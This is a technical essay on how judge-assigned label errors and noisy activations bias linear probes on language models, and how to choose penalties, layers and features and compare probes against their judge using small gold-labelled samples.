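The closest equivalent on language-model activations is in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks, with at most 1,024 training examples each, and randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 activations per layer, so an unpenalised probe could have fitted any labelling perfectly. They compared ordinary logistic probes with probes on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features. The autoencoder features gave no meaningful advantage in AUC at any noise level. The paper does not examine how the flips changed the probe weights.

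*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes a smaller check on the Pythia language models. Flipping 5–15% of a probe's training labels slightly reduced the correlation between the probe's output and matching autoencoder features. The length of w doesn't affect a correlation, so the check could only have detected changes in direction.

Khan and Misri (2026) measured how label noise affects text classification in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. A language model wrote and labelled 2,818 training messages, such as support tickets to route to a department. They then replaced some of the labels and fine-tuned a smaller language model on the messages. Replacing 10% of the labels at random made no detectable difference to the smaller model's accuracy, while replacing 20% lowered it by 3.4 points and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7.

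The type of label error also mattered. When Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the labels with the most easily confused wrong option, the fine-tuned model lost 7.4 points, more than twice as much as with random replacements. They ran each noise setting only once.

These results are harder to apply to probes because fine-tuning also changes the activations. The same is true of the flipped-label experiments in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026).

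### Setting the penalty and finding memorised mistakes

A researcher with judge labels and a modest gold sample can set the penalty as follows:

1. Standardise the activations, and keep the gold examples out of the probe's training data.
2. Train probes on the judge's labels over a wide range of penalties. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten values of C between 0.00001 and 100,000.
3. Score each probe on half of the gold sample, using the true labels, and keep the penalty that does best. If it is at the end of the range, extend the range.
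4. Measure the chosen probe's performance on the other half.

Judge-labelled validation data are not always useless for this. If the judge's errors are class-conditional, the AUC against its labels is related to the true AUC by

judge AUC − ½ = (PPV + NPV − 1) · (true AUC − ½)

so on average both rank the probes in the same order. The differences are smaller, however. For a judge with a PPV of 38% on a rare property, a real improvement of 2 points would appear as less than 1. And if the errors depend on the input, judge labels reward a probe for copying them. Kantamneni and colleagues refused to let corrupted validation data choose between methods, even though their flips were random.

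Gold labels are essential for choosing the penalty when the probabilities matter, because log-loss on judge labels favours weights that reproduce the judge's compressed probabilities. Khan and Misri's model shows a similar effect. They adjusted its confidence on data with the same share of wrong labels as the training set, and in every noisy run its average confidence ended up below its accuracy.

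A small gold sample is enough to rule out a bad penalty. If two probes differ in correctness on 10% of examples, the difference in their accuracy on 200 gold examples has a standard error of about 2.2 points. That is too large to separate neighbouring penalties but easily small enough to detect a loss like EfficientNet-B0's. When several penalties score about the same, the strongest is a sensible choice because it leaves the probe the least room to fit the judge's mistakes.

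Training accuracy shows whether the probe has fitted the judge's mistakes. A probe that always gave the true answer would agree with the judge only as often as the judge is right. If the judge is wrong on a share e of the training examples and the probe matches a share a of its labels, then the probe must reproduce at least

(a − (1 − e)) / e

of the mistakes. For a judge that is 90% accurate and a probe that matches 98% of its training labels, that is at least 80% of them. A probe that matches every label has reproduced every mistake.

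A good probe should score lower on noisy training labels than on clean test labels, so higher accuracy on the training labels is a bad sign. For ResNet-18 with 40% flipped labels, training accuracy was 21.7 points above clean test accuracy with all the features, and 4.1 points above it with the best 40 components.

A probe can reproduce the judge's mistakes because it memorised them or because it learned a pattern behind them. Testing the probe on gold-labelled examples outside the training set that the judge got wrong can show which. If the probe agrees with the judge much less often on these examples than on the training mistakes, it has mostly memorised the training mistakes, and a stronger penalty or more examples should help. If it agrees about as often, it has learned the pattern, and changing the penalty may do little.

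Kantamneni and colleagues may have found a case of learned habits in CoLA, a dataset of sentences that people labelled as grammatical or not. They treated the majority vote of three language models as the truth, and by that standard about 25% of the original labels were wrong. On held-out sentences, a logistic probe trained on the original labels was about as accurate as those labels, but it did considerably worse than the autoencoder-based probes on the sentences whose original labels disagreed with the vote. The labels of those sentences were not in its training data, so it cannot have memorised them. Either it learned the annotators' typical mistakes, or the majority vote was wrong about some of these sentences.

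## Errors in the activations themselves

So far the labels have contained errors but the inputs have been exact, so the classical attenuation theorem has not applied. It does apply when the recorded inputs are an imperfect copy of the inputs whose weights the researcher wants to know. Suppose a network runs at full precision and a researcher stores its activations in 4 bits to save disk space. A probe trained on the stored activations has noisy inputs. If the network itself runs in 4 bits, it computes with the rounded activations, so the same probe has exact inputs.

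Sparse autoencoders can introduce errors in two ways. Their reconstructions omit part of the activation vector, and a researcher may treat one feature as equivalent to a concept, such as hedged wording, when the feature stays inactive on some hedged answers and fires on some plain ones.

Someone who can't access a model's activations may have a second model read its text and probe the second model instead. If the probe is meant to detect something in the text, the second model's activations are exact inputs. They are noisy only as a substitute for the first model's activations, and the relationship is more complicated than added noise because the two models' activations have different coordinates. The second model also can't recover information missing from the text, such as the first model's uncertainty.

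A classifier may use a judge's score as an input, such as a rating from 1 to 10 alongside a probe's output. If the judge gives a different rating when asked again, the input is noisy.

### Noise in one input changes the other weights

Let the outcome be w·x plus unrelated noise, and let the recorded inputs be x + u, where the error u has mean zero and is unrelated to x and to the outcome. This is called classical error. The covariance of the recorded inputs with the outcome is Σx w, where Σx is the covariance matrix of the true inputs. The covariance matrix of the recorded inputs is Σx + Σu, where Σu is that of the error. Least squares multiplies the first by the inverse of the second, so in a large sample

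w_fit = (Σx + Σu)⁻¹ Σx w

This is the attenuation formula when there is only one input. With several inputs, the matrix in front of w usually makes each estimated weight a mix of the true weights. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* that noise in a single input can bias the weights of all the other inputs, even those measured exactly.

Suppose two features each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the true weights are (1, 0), so only the first feature matters. The first is recorded with added noise of variance 0.25, and the second without noise. Then Σx w = (1, 0.8), and the recorded covariance matrix has 1.25 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Solving gives fitted weights of about (0.59, 0.33). The first feature loses 41% of its weight, and the irrelevant second feature gets a weight more than half as large as the first's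 fitted weight.

Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in course notes based on their textbook on measurement error, give formulas for each part of this result. The noisy feature keeps a share

λ = r / (r + noise variance)

of its weight, where r is the variance of the feature that the other inputs cannot predict. Here r is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so λ is 0.36/0.61, or 0.59. On its own, the feature would have kept 0.8. The second feature gains (1 − λ) times 0.8, the slope for predicting the first feature from it, because it helps to fill in what the noise has hidden.

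The gain is added to the second feature's true weight. If that weight were −0.2, the fitted weight would be +0.13, which has the wrong sign. More data would only make a researcher more confident that the sign was positive.

Activations are often highly correlated, so a small amount of noise can shrink a probe's weights substantially. If the other inputs predict 99% of an activation's variance, noise equal to 1% of its variance halves its weight. Carroll and Ruppert describe a similar problem in a study of breast cancer and saturated fat. After accounting for the other inputs, recorded fat intake had a variance of 0.217, and data from another survey suggested that 0.171 of it was noise. If so, the fitted logistic weight of −0.97 would be about a fifth of the true one.

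When every activation has independent noise of the same variance τ², the formula becomes (Σx + τ²I)⁻¹Σx w. With exact inputs, a penalty of τ² on the squared length of the weights would give the same result. Along a principal component with variance v, the probe keeps v/(v + τ²) of its weight. Rounding to an evenly spaced grid acts roughly like noise with a variance of one twelfth of the squared step. If a 4-bit format spreads its 16 levels over ten standard deviations of a standardised activation, that variance is 0.033. A component with variance 10 would keep nearly all its weight, but one with variance 0.05 would keep only 61%. With 8 bits, the smaller component would keep more than 99%.

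Yes-or-no features need a different formula because their errors, like a judge's, depend on the true value. Suppose a concept is present in 10% of answers, and an autoencoder feature fires on 70% of those answers and 5% of the others. If the feature's mistakes are otherwise unrelated to the outcome, a least-squares slope on this feature alone is PPV + NPV − 1 = 0.57 times the slope on the concept, where PPV and NPV are the feature's predictive values for the concept. If the probe also includes other features that correlate with the concept, their weights can capture some of the concept's association with the outcome that this feature misses.

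The noise in a judge's scores is fairly easy to measure. If the judge rates each answer twice independently, the variance of the noise is half the average squared difference between the two ratings. Averaging m independent ratings divides this variance by m. But repeated ratings don't reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time, so this method measures only the random part of the error.

### The logistic version

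A logistic probe needs an approximation. If the inputs and the noise are Gaussian, the recorded values leave the true log-odds w·x uncertain by some variance v, and averaging the logistic curve over that uncertainty flattens it. The fitted weights are approximately

w_fit ≈ (Σx + Σu)⁻¹ Σx w / √(1 + 0.35v)

The square root shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so their direction is the same as in linear regression. By Li and Duan's theorem, this direction is exact in a large sample. With true weights of (1, 0) in the two-feature case, the square root reduces the weights by only 2–3%, so the linear formula is accurate enough. With true weights of (5, 0), it removes another third, leaving about (1.95, 1.08).

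Carroll and Ruppert use the linear formula, without the square root. They say it works extremely well for logistic regression with a normally distributed input, provided the error is "not too large". For a strong probe, this condition applies to v, which depends on the size of the weights as well as the noise.

Stefanski and Carroll (1985), in *Covariate Measurement Error in Logistic Regression*, derived a version that does not require Gaussian inputs. It holds when the sample is large and the noise is small. If p is the true probability at x, and x includes a constant 1 for the intercept, the fitted weights are approximately

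w − S⁻¹ [ E(p(1 − p)) Σu w + ½ (w·Σu w) E(p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) x) ]

where S is the average of p(1 − p) times the matrix of products of the inputs. The first term in the brackets produces the same kind of shrinkage as in linear regression. The second term comes from the bend in the logistic curve and can push the other way.

Stefanski and Carroll found that noise in the input usually shrinks the weight in a logistic regression with one input and no intercept, but can increase it if most cases have a very high or very low probability. They called this "completely at odds with the linear regression case". For example, if the input is either +a or −a before noise is added, their formula implies that a little noise increases the weight when the two true probabilities are above 0.92 and below 0.08. Probes for clearly represented concepts can have probabilities that extreme, so noise in their inputs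 doesn't guarantee smaller weights.

The problem came from the Framingham Heart Study, which related heart disease to risk factors such as blood pressure. In one group of men aged 45–54, about a quarter of the variation in blood-pressure readings was within the same person. Stefanski and Carroll simulated studies of 300 and 600 people with values based on those data. The ordinary estimate was more biased than the corrected ones but varied less from sample to sample. They concluded that correction is seldom worthwhile in small samples.

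### What a sparsity penalty selects

Researchers often use the lasso to find the few features that matter. It adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights. (This λ is unrelated to the share λ above.) The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero weights count as selected.

Suppose the lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus the penalty in the two-feature case, with plenty of data. With exact inputs, any λ between 0 and 1 keeps the first feature and drops the second, which has no effect. With the noise, a model that uses only the first feature leaves errors that correlate with the second, so the lasso keeps both until λ reaches 0.44. By then the first feature's weight has also fallen to 0.44.

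Sørensen, Frigessi and Thoresen (2015), in *Measurement Error in Lasso*, proved the general result for linear regression. As the sample grows and the penalty goes to zero, the lasso's weights approach the same (Σx + Σu)⁻¹Σx w as least squares. They also found a condition under which the lasso can still select the right features. Write R for the relevant features, I for the irrelevant ones, and Σ for Σx + Σu. The condition is

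Σ(I, R) Σ(R, R)⁻¹ Σu(R, R) − Σu(I, R) = 0

In the two-feature case, the left side is 0.8/1.25 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.16, so the condition fails. The condition holds if the relevant and irrelevant features are uncorrelated, in both their true values and their noise, or if Σu is a multiple of Σx. Neither is likely for activations, because features in the same layer are often correlated, while noise such as rounding error is roughly independent from one activation to the next.

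In the preprint of the same paper, Sørensen, Frigessi and Thoresen (2012) simulated 100 examples with 500 inputs each, of which 5 or 10 were relevant. They drew the relevant weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, added noise to every input, and chose the penalty by ten-fold cross-validation. They compared the ordinary lasso with a corrected one, which subtracts the known contribution of the noise from the loss. In one design the inputs were independent, and in another they formed ten blocks of 50, with neighbours in a block correlated at 0.8. The table gives averages over 200 runs in which the noise had a variance of 0.4 and each true input had a variance of 1.

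| Inputs | Relevant inputs | Relevant found: ordinary, corrected | Irrelevant selected: ordinary, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 3.8, 3.6 | 23, 12 |
| Independent | 10 | 6.4, 5.8 | 28, 12 |
| In blocks | 5 | 3.8, 3.2 | 35, 10 |
| In blocks | 10 | 6.4, 4.4 | 44, 11 |

The ordinary lasso selected many more irrelevant inputs when the inputs were correlated, as the theory suggests, but it still selected 23–28 when they were independent and the condition held. The condition concerns large samples, and cross-validation tends to choose a penalty too weak for accurate selection even without noise. The simulations never used exact inputs, so they don't show how many of the false selections were due to noise. In the hardest setting, the corrected lasso found two fewer of the ten relevant inputs than the ordinary lasso did.

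Sørensen and colleagues also applied a logistic version to gene measurements from 144 kidney tumours, to predict which would relapse. The ordinary lasso selected 22 genes, and the corrected lasso selected 11. Nobody knows which genes predict relapse, so this shows only that the correction changes the selection considerably.

Cross-validation doesn't detect the problem. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague explain that its score is biased when the validation inputs are noisy too. In the two-feature case, the probe explains 80% of the outcome's variance without the irrelevant feature and 85% with it, so cross-validation favors a lasso fit that keeps it. Keeping the feature is the right choice for someone who only wants predictions.

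### When the uncorrected probe is the right one

A trained probe is applied to recorded activations, which differ from the true ones. If they have the same kind of noise as the training data, least squares has already found the best linear predictor. The weight on the irrelevant feature improves the probe's predictions, and correcting the weights would make those predictions worse.

The table below shows the mean squared error in the two-feature case, assuming the outcome exactly equals the first feature. The training noise has a variance of 0.25. A perfect correction would restore the true weights.

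| Noise variance in deployment | Uncorrected weights (0.59, 0.33) | Corrected weights (1, 0) | Best weights for that noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

If the noise is the same in training and deployment, correcting the weights increases the error by about two thirds. Correction helps when the noise disappears after training, as it would if a researcher trained a probe on 4-bit copies and then ran it on live activations at full precision. If the noise gets worse, the corrected weights do even worse, and the probe needs retraining on inputs as noisy as those in deployment. This would happen with a classifier trained on the average of five judge ratings but given only one in deployment.

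*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2024) describes the same shrinkage as a bias in astronomers' predictions. In simulations with 10,000 examples and perfect labels, input noise as large as the spread of the true inputs halved the slope of the predictions against the true values, so high values came out too low and low values too high. This is a problem for an astronomer who wants to know the range of stellar ages, but the predictions can still have the smallest possible average error, because an extreme reading is often extreme partly by chance.

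The distribution of the true inputs also has to stay the same. Carroll and Ruppert compare two studies that gave the same food questionnaire to nurses in the Boston area and to a national sample. The variance of differences between measurements, which reflects the error, was almost the same, at 47 for the nurses and 45 for the national sample. The variance of their sums, which also reflects real differences in diet, was 152 for the nurses and 296 for the national sample. The same noise therefore causes less attenuation in the national sample. A probe trained on a narrow set of prompts may likewise have weights that are too small for a more varied set, even if the noise in its inputs hasn't changed.

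Correction is necessary when the goal is to interpret the weights. A researcher who took (0.59, 0.33) to show what the outcome depends on would be wrong about the second feature, even if the probe predicted well.

### Berkson error, and noise in both inputs and labels

In classical error, the recorded value is the true value plus noise, whereas in Berkson error, the true value is the recorded value plus noise that is unrelated to the recorded value. Berkson error arises when a group average replaces individual values, as when a study assigns the same exposure to all workers with the same job. Compressing activations by replacing each vector with the average of a cluster of similar vectors has the same effect. An autoencoder's reconstruction error is close to Berkson error if it is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, which a researcher can check with the original activations. In linear regression,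 Berkson error makes the weights less precise but does not bias them. In a logistic probe, it shrinks all the weights by roughly the square-root factor above, where v is now the variance of w·u, without changing their direction.

When the inputs have classical error and the judge's label errors are class-conditional and unrelated to the input noise, the two effects multiply in a least-squares probe:

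w_fit = J (Σx + Σu)⁻¹ Σx w

With a J of 0.8, the weights on the two features fall from (0.59, 0.33) to (0.47, 0.26). The label errors shorten the vector, but the false weight on the second feature comes entirely from the input noise. Correcting only for the judge's error rates would therefore restore the weights to (0.59, 0.33), not to the true (1, 0).

Boe, Tinker and Shaw (2020), in *An Approximate Quasi-Likelihood Approach for Error-Prone Failure Time Outcomes and Exposures*, addressed both problems in a study of diet and diabetes that relied on participants' own reports of each. They first estimated the weights with a model that allowed for the known error rates of the reported diagnoses, then corrected those weights for the noise in reported diet. In their simulations, this left little bias, while ignoring both kinds of error produced extreme bias. They modeled the time until diagnosis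 rather than using logistic regression, but the same two steps apply to a probe.

If the same judge supplies both a score used as an input and the training labels, its errors in the two are unlikely to be independent. An answer that the judge overrates will tend to get both a high score and a label of 1. The least-squares formula then gains an extra term, (Σx + Σu)⁻¹ times the covariance between the input errors and the label errors, which can make the score's weight too large. In the extreme case, the label is 1 exactly when the score exceeds a threshold, so the score predicts the label perfectly no matter how often both are wrong.

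## Choosing layers, features and probes with judge labels

A language model has dozens of layers, an autoencoder has thousands of features, and there are several ways to fit a classifier to either. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the probe with the highest AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If true labels are scarce, they have to use judge labels for this comparison too, so the judge's mistakes can affect which probe they pick as well as its weights.

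### AUC against a judge's labels

When the labels come from a judge, the AUC compares a random example that the judge marked 1 with a random example that it marked 0. Either label may be wrong, so there are four kinds of pair:

| Judge's 1 is truly | Judge's 0 is truly | Share of pairs | Chance that the judge's 1 scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | PPV · NPV | AUC |
| 1 | 1 | PPV · (1 − NPV) | ½ |
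| 0 | 0 | (1 − PPV) · NPV | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | (1 − PPV) · (1 − NPV) | 1 − AUC |

The two values of ½ assume class-conditional noise. The mislabelled examples are then a random sample of their true class, so neither member of a pair with the same true label is more likely to score higher. Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and subtracting ½ gives the formula used earlier for comparing penalties:

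AUC* − ½ = (PPV + NPV − 1) · (AUC − ½)

where AUC* is the AUC against the judge's labels. The factor is the one by which the same errors shrink a difference-in-means probe. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved an equivalent formula, which holds for any score and not only for linear probes.

With a factor of 0.8, a probe with a true AUC of 0.95 scores 0.86 on the judge's labels. With a factor of 0.38, which corresponds to GPT-5 mini's error rates when 5% of answers are hallucinated, it scores 0.67. The maximum score is ½ plus half the factor, so a perfect probe would score 0.90 and 0.69 in these two cases. If a probe scores clearly above the maximum, either the estimated error rates are wrong for these data or the judge's errors depend on the input.

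### Comparing layers on the same labels

If all the probes face the same judge-labelled examples, they share the same factor, and their expected order is correct. The gaps between them shrink, however, while chance variation does not. Suppose that one layer's true AUC is 2 points higher than another's, and that the measured difference has a standard error of 1 point:

| Factor | True AUC of 0.95 appears as | Expected gap | Chance of picking the better layer | Examples needed to make up for the errors |
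|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.0 points | 98% | 1× |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 1.6 points | 95% | 1.6× |
| 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.0 point | 83% | 4.3× |
| 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.8 points | 78% | 6.9× |

The third row uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rates on TRIVIA+. The last column is the inverse square of the factor, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of examples. That column is only a rough guide, since label errors can also change the standard error.

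With a fixed labelling budget, it is usually better to label more examples than to label the same ones repeatedly. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves this for finding the more accurate of two classifiers, and a similar calculation works for AUC. If a judge has α = β = 20% and the classes are equally common, the factor is 0.6, and making up for the judge's errors takes 2.8 times as many examples with one label each. A majority vote of three such judges with independent errors raises the factor to 0.79 and requires only 1.6 times as many examples, but with three labels each, that takes 4.8 times as many labels.

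Accuracy is a riskier measure than AUC for this purpose. Under class-conditional noise, each false positive by the probe lowers its measured accuracy by only 1 − 2α times as much as it should, and each false negative by only 1 − 2β times as much. For Sonnet on TRIVIA+, these factors are 0.42 and 0.64, so accuracy measured on its labels favours probes that flag too many answers. Suppose that on 1,000 answers one probe makes 110 false positives and 50 false negatives, and another makes 50 and 100. The second probe makes 10 fewer errors, but the first would match about 7 more of the judge's labels.

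Menon and colleagues show that balanced error, the average of a classifier's false-positive and false-negative rates, ranks classifiers in the same order on corrupted labels as on true ones, just as AUC does. They also prove that no other weighting of the two rates, measured on corrupted labels, has the same simple relation to its true value under every kind of class-conditional corruption they consider. AUC or balanced error is therefore the natural choice for comparing layers when the judge's two error rates differ.

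The length of a probe's weight vector is not a good way to choose a layer. Judge errors shrink a logistic probe's weights more at layers with a stronger signal, so the lengths for good and mediocre layers become more similar. Activations may also differ in scale between layers, which changes the lengths even when every label is right.

### Comparing different concepts

The order of the measured AUCs is no longer reliable when the probes have different labels. Suppose that probes for toxicity and truthfulness both have a true AUC of 0.95, but the factor is 0.9 for the toxicity judge and 0.6 for the truthfulness judge. The measured AUCs would be 0.91 and 0.77, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network represents toxicity more clearly.

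A single judge can cause the same problem if the prevalence varies. *HALP* reports a detector's AUC in eight domains, where the share of answers labelled as hallucinated ranged from 5.9% to 46.9%. If the judge had α = β = 3% everywhere, the factor would be 0.50 in the domain with the lowest share and 0.94 in the one with the highest. A true AUC of 0.95 in both domains would then be measured as 0.73 in the first and 0.92 in the second.

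The reported AUCs don't follow that pattern. The detector scored 0.456 in the domain with the most hallucinations, which is worse than guessing. Class-conditional errors can't turn a good ranking into a bad one while J is positive, so the detector probably failed there. In two domains with hallucination rates of about 7%, it scored 0.855 and 0.863, although the judge's assumed error rates would limit even a perfect detector to about 0.80. The judge must have made fewer false positives than assumed in those domains, or some of its errors must have followed patterns that the detector also learned.

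Interpretability studies often compare concepts whose labels come from different sources. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness at every layer of two small language models. Its reasoning labels are exact by construction because they record which of two question sets an example came from, but its sentiment labels depend on readers' opinions. A difference in accuracy between the reasoning and sentiment probes could therefore be partly due to the labels.

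The paper's main result is less exposed to this problem. Palit and colleagues traced which sparse features of the network contributed to each probe's score, and found that the structure of the resulting graph predicted the probe's accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The graphs also predicted how accuracy varied between layers for a single concept, where the labels don't change.

With a gold sample for each concept, one can estimate the factor and reverse the formula. In the truthfulness example, dividing 0.27 by 0.6 and adding ½ recovers the true AUC of 0.95. But the result is sensitive to the factor. If the estimate of 0.6 could be off by 0.05 either way, the corrected AUC could be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.99. When the gold sample is large enough, calculating the AUC on it directly is simpler.

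Some concepts are also harder than others because the correct label is uncertain. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the highest AUC any classifier could reach, using soft labels such as the average of several yes-or-no labels per example. One could then compare each probe with the maximum for its concept. The bound on the estimation error has two terms. The first falls with the square root of the number of labels per example, and the second with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving the second takes eight times as many examples. Repeated labels from one judge are poorly suited to this estimate because they don't reveal the judge's consistent mistakes.

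### Selecting features

A common way to choose features is to compare each one's average among the examples labelled 1 with its average among those labelled 0, and keep the features with the largest differences. Class-conditional errors multiply every expected difference by PPV + NPV − 1, so they don't change the expected ranking here either. But a useful feature has to stand out from thousands of useless ones, some of which will have large differences by chance.

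Suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 features with equal variance, and only one is related to the concept. That feature's true averages in the two classes differ by half a standard deviation. With 512 correctly labeled examples per class, the difference is 8 standard errors, while the largest chance difference among the other features is typically about 4, so the relevant feature ranks first almost every time. If the judge's errors multiply the difference by 0.8, it falls to 6.4 standard errors, which is still enough. At 0.38, it falls to 3.0, and the feature would make the top 16 only about 40% of the time. Restoring the difference to 8 standard errors would then take about 7,100 examples in total instead of 1,024.

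Kantamneni and colleagues selected features this way in their experiments on 113 tasks. They expected autoencoder features to help when labels were wrong, since a probe on a few meaningful features has less room to fit mistakes. But when they flipped training labels at random, a probe on 128 of about 16,000 autoencoder features did no better on average than an ordinary logistic probe. One possible reason, based on the calculation above, is that the flips also make the right features harder to select. With balanced classes and 40% of labels flipped, the factor is 0.2, so reliable selection takes 25 times as many examples.

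When the labels were correct and the test data resembled the training data, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the highest validation AUC and reported its test AUC. They did not do this with flipped labels because the validation labels were unreliable too. Their caution makes sense because random flips shrink the expected gaps between methods, even though flip rates below 50% don't change their expected order. At 40% flips, a true gap of 2 points would shrink to 0.4 points, which would be hard to detect with a validation set drawn from at most 1,024 examples. At 50%, the expected gap would be zero.

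Choosing the best of many candidates is unreliable even with correct labels. In the standard setting, the autoencoder probes had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUC. A judge's errors make bad choices more likely, so it helps to limit the comparison to a few plausible layers and methods.

Input-dependent errors also change the expected ranking. In the earlier example of a judge that over-flags hedged answers, hedging is unrelated to the truth, but 56% of the answers that the judge marks 1 are hedged, compared with 43% of those it marks 0. This 13-point difference would rank a hedging feature above any yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to hedging and has a true difference of less than about 16 points. More data from the same judge would make this wrong ranking more likely.

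A feature can also rank highly because of an accident in the data, even when every label is correct. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. An ordinary logistic probe had learned the same shortcut, which they discovered by checking where it scored highest on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

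The tracing method of Palit and colleagues could help find similar shortcuts in a judge-labelled probe, though they did not test this use. In Gemma-2-2B, removing features that contributed to the toxicity probe, but not to the next token, lowered the probe's average score from 103 to 41 without changing any generated tokens. If removing features for hedging or length had a similarly large effect on a hallucination probe, it would be worth checking whether the judge's labels also depend on hedging or length.

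### When judge labels favour a copy of the judge

If the judge's errors depend on the input, a probe can improve its score on the judge's labels by predicting those errors. On TRIVIA+, a probe that always gave the true answer would have an AUC of only 0.74 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels, while one that copied those labels would have an AUC of 1.

Chen and colleagues measured this effect by scoring the same hallucination detectors against different sets of test labels. The table gives their F1 scores for four detectors, all of which used correct labels for any training or tuning:

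| Detector | Clean labels | Judge's labels | 15% random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with three worked examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| Claude with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

The detector with three worked examples is the second version of the judge described earlier, so they make mostly the same mistakes. Its F1 rose from 0.692 on clean labels to 0.929 on the judge's labels, and its lead over the fine-tuned model grew from 0.03 to 0.22. SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer for consistency with further answers, was the most accurate of the four on clean labels, at 76%, but came third on the judge's labels.

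The fine-tuned model's higher F1 is not good evidence that it copied the judge. The judge flagged about 47% of answers when 35% were hallucinated, and F1 tends to rise when there are more positives. The model's accuracy fell from 73% to 69%.

Random flips lowered every score, including the fine-tuned model's, which fell from 0.663 to 0.620. The fine-tuned model still moved from last place to first, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Unlike AUC, F1 doesn't necessarily preserve the order of detectors under random flips. Chen and colleagues also chose the thresholds of the fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT to maximise F1. If they did so separately for each set of labels, that would have favoured those two detectors.

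A probe and a judge can make the same mistakes even if they don't share a model. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that AUC is too high if the judge tends to err in the same direction as the detector's score, and too low if it tends to err in the opposite direction. Answer length may link the judge's errors to the detector's score. Some automatic measures of correctness mark long answers as wrong because a smaller proportion of their words match a short reference answer. A detector that gives long answers high scores then looks better than it is.

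Santilli and colleagues tested eight kinds of detector, including logistic probes, on four datasets and four language models. Changing only the method of labelling answers as correct or incorrect changed the detectors' ranking. Answer length, used alone as a detector, did about as well as real detectors when the labels came from any of several measures based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when they came from language-model judges. Those judges also agreed best with people on 450 hand-labelled answers, so they seem the better choice, provided the judge is not also part of the detector.

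*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a similar change in ranking among six detectors that need no training. On Mistral-7B's answers to questions from Google searches, the detector based on the model's confidence in its own words had an AUC of 0.852 against word-overlap labels and 0.584 against GPT-4o mini's labels. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, fell only from 0.836 to 0.729 and rose from fourth place to first. If both sets of labels had class-conditional errors, the ranking should have stayed the same apart from chance, so at least one set probably has errors that depend on the answers.

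*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan) proves that, for a broad class of input-dependent errors, an algorithm that, given enough data, finds the best possible ranking for the noisy labels also finds the best one for the true labels. But researchers usually have to choose between imperfect probes, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the better of two imperfect probes will have the higher AUC on the judge's labels.

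### Finding out whether a probe is better than its judge

The judge's labels can't show that a probe is more accurate than the judge, because the judge scores 100% against its own labels. A probe can still improve on its judge. In an example from Cannings and colleagues, linear discriminant analysis trained on labels that were 30% wrong misclassified only 8.6% of examples. The labels had been flipped at random, so the classifier could not predict the errors. The judge's mistakes on TRIVIA+ were less random, and the Mistral model that Chen and colleagues trained on the judge's labels was 70% accurate, compared with 75% for the judge.

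The most efficient test is to have people label the cases where the probe and the judge disagree. When the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference in accuracy. When they disagree about a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is right. The steps are:

1. Run the probe, with its threshold fixed, on judge-labelled examples that it was not trained on.
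2. Draw a random sample of the disagreements.
3. Ask people to label them without seeing either answer.
4. Subtract the judge's share of correct answers from the probe's, and multiply by the share of all examples on which they disagreed.

Suppose the probe and the judge disagree on 1,200 of 10,000 answers, and the probe is right on 116 of 200 sampled disagreements, or 58%. The probe is then more accurate than the judge by 12% × (58% − 42%), or 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 3.6. A random sample of 200 from all the answers would contain only about 24 disagreements, and the margin of error on the difference would be almost 5 points.

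This test measures the difference between the two accuracies but not the accuracies themselves. Measuring those also requires hand labels for some of the agreements. It also helps to count the results separately for hedged and plain answers, or for long and short ones, because a probe can be more accurate overall and still reproduce one of the judge's biases.

The same approach works for choosing between two judges. In *The Illusion of Progress*, three people labeled 200 answers, chosen to include many cases where word overlap and GPT-4o mini disagreed. GPT-4o mini's labels had an F1 of 0.83 against the human consensus, and the word-overlap labels had 0.57. The sample was deliberately difficult, so these figures are not error rates for the whole dataset.

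Judge labels can't replace much of this manual work once a probe is about as good as its judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied methods that evaluate a model by combining many judge labels with a few true ones. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, these methods help at most as much as doubling the number of true labels.

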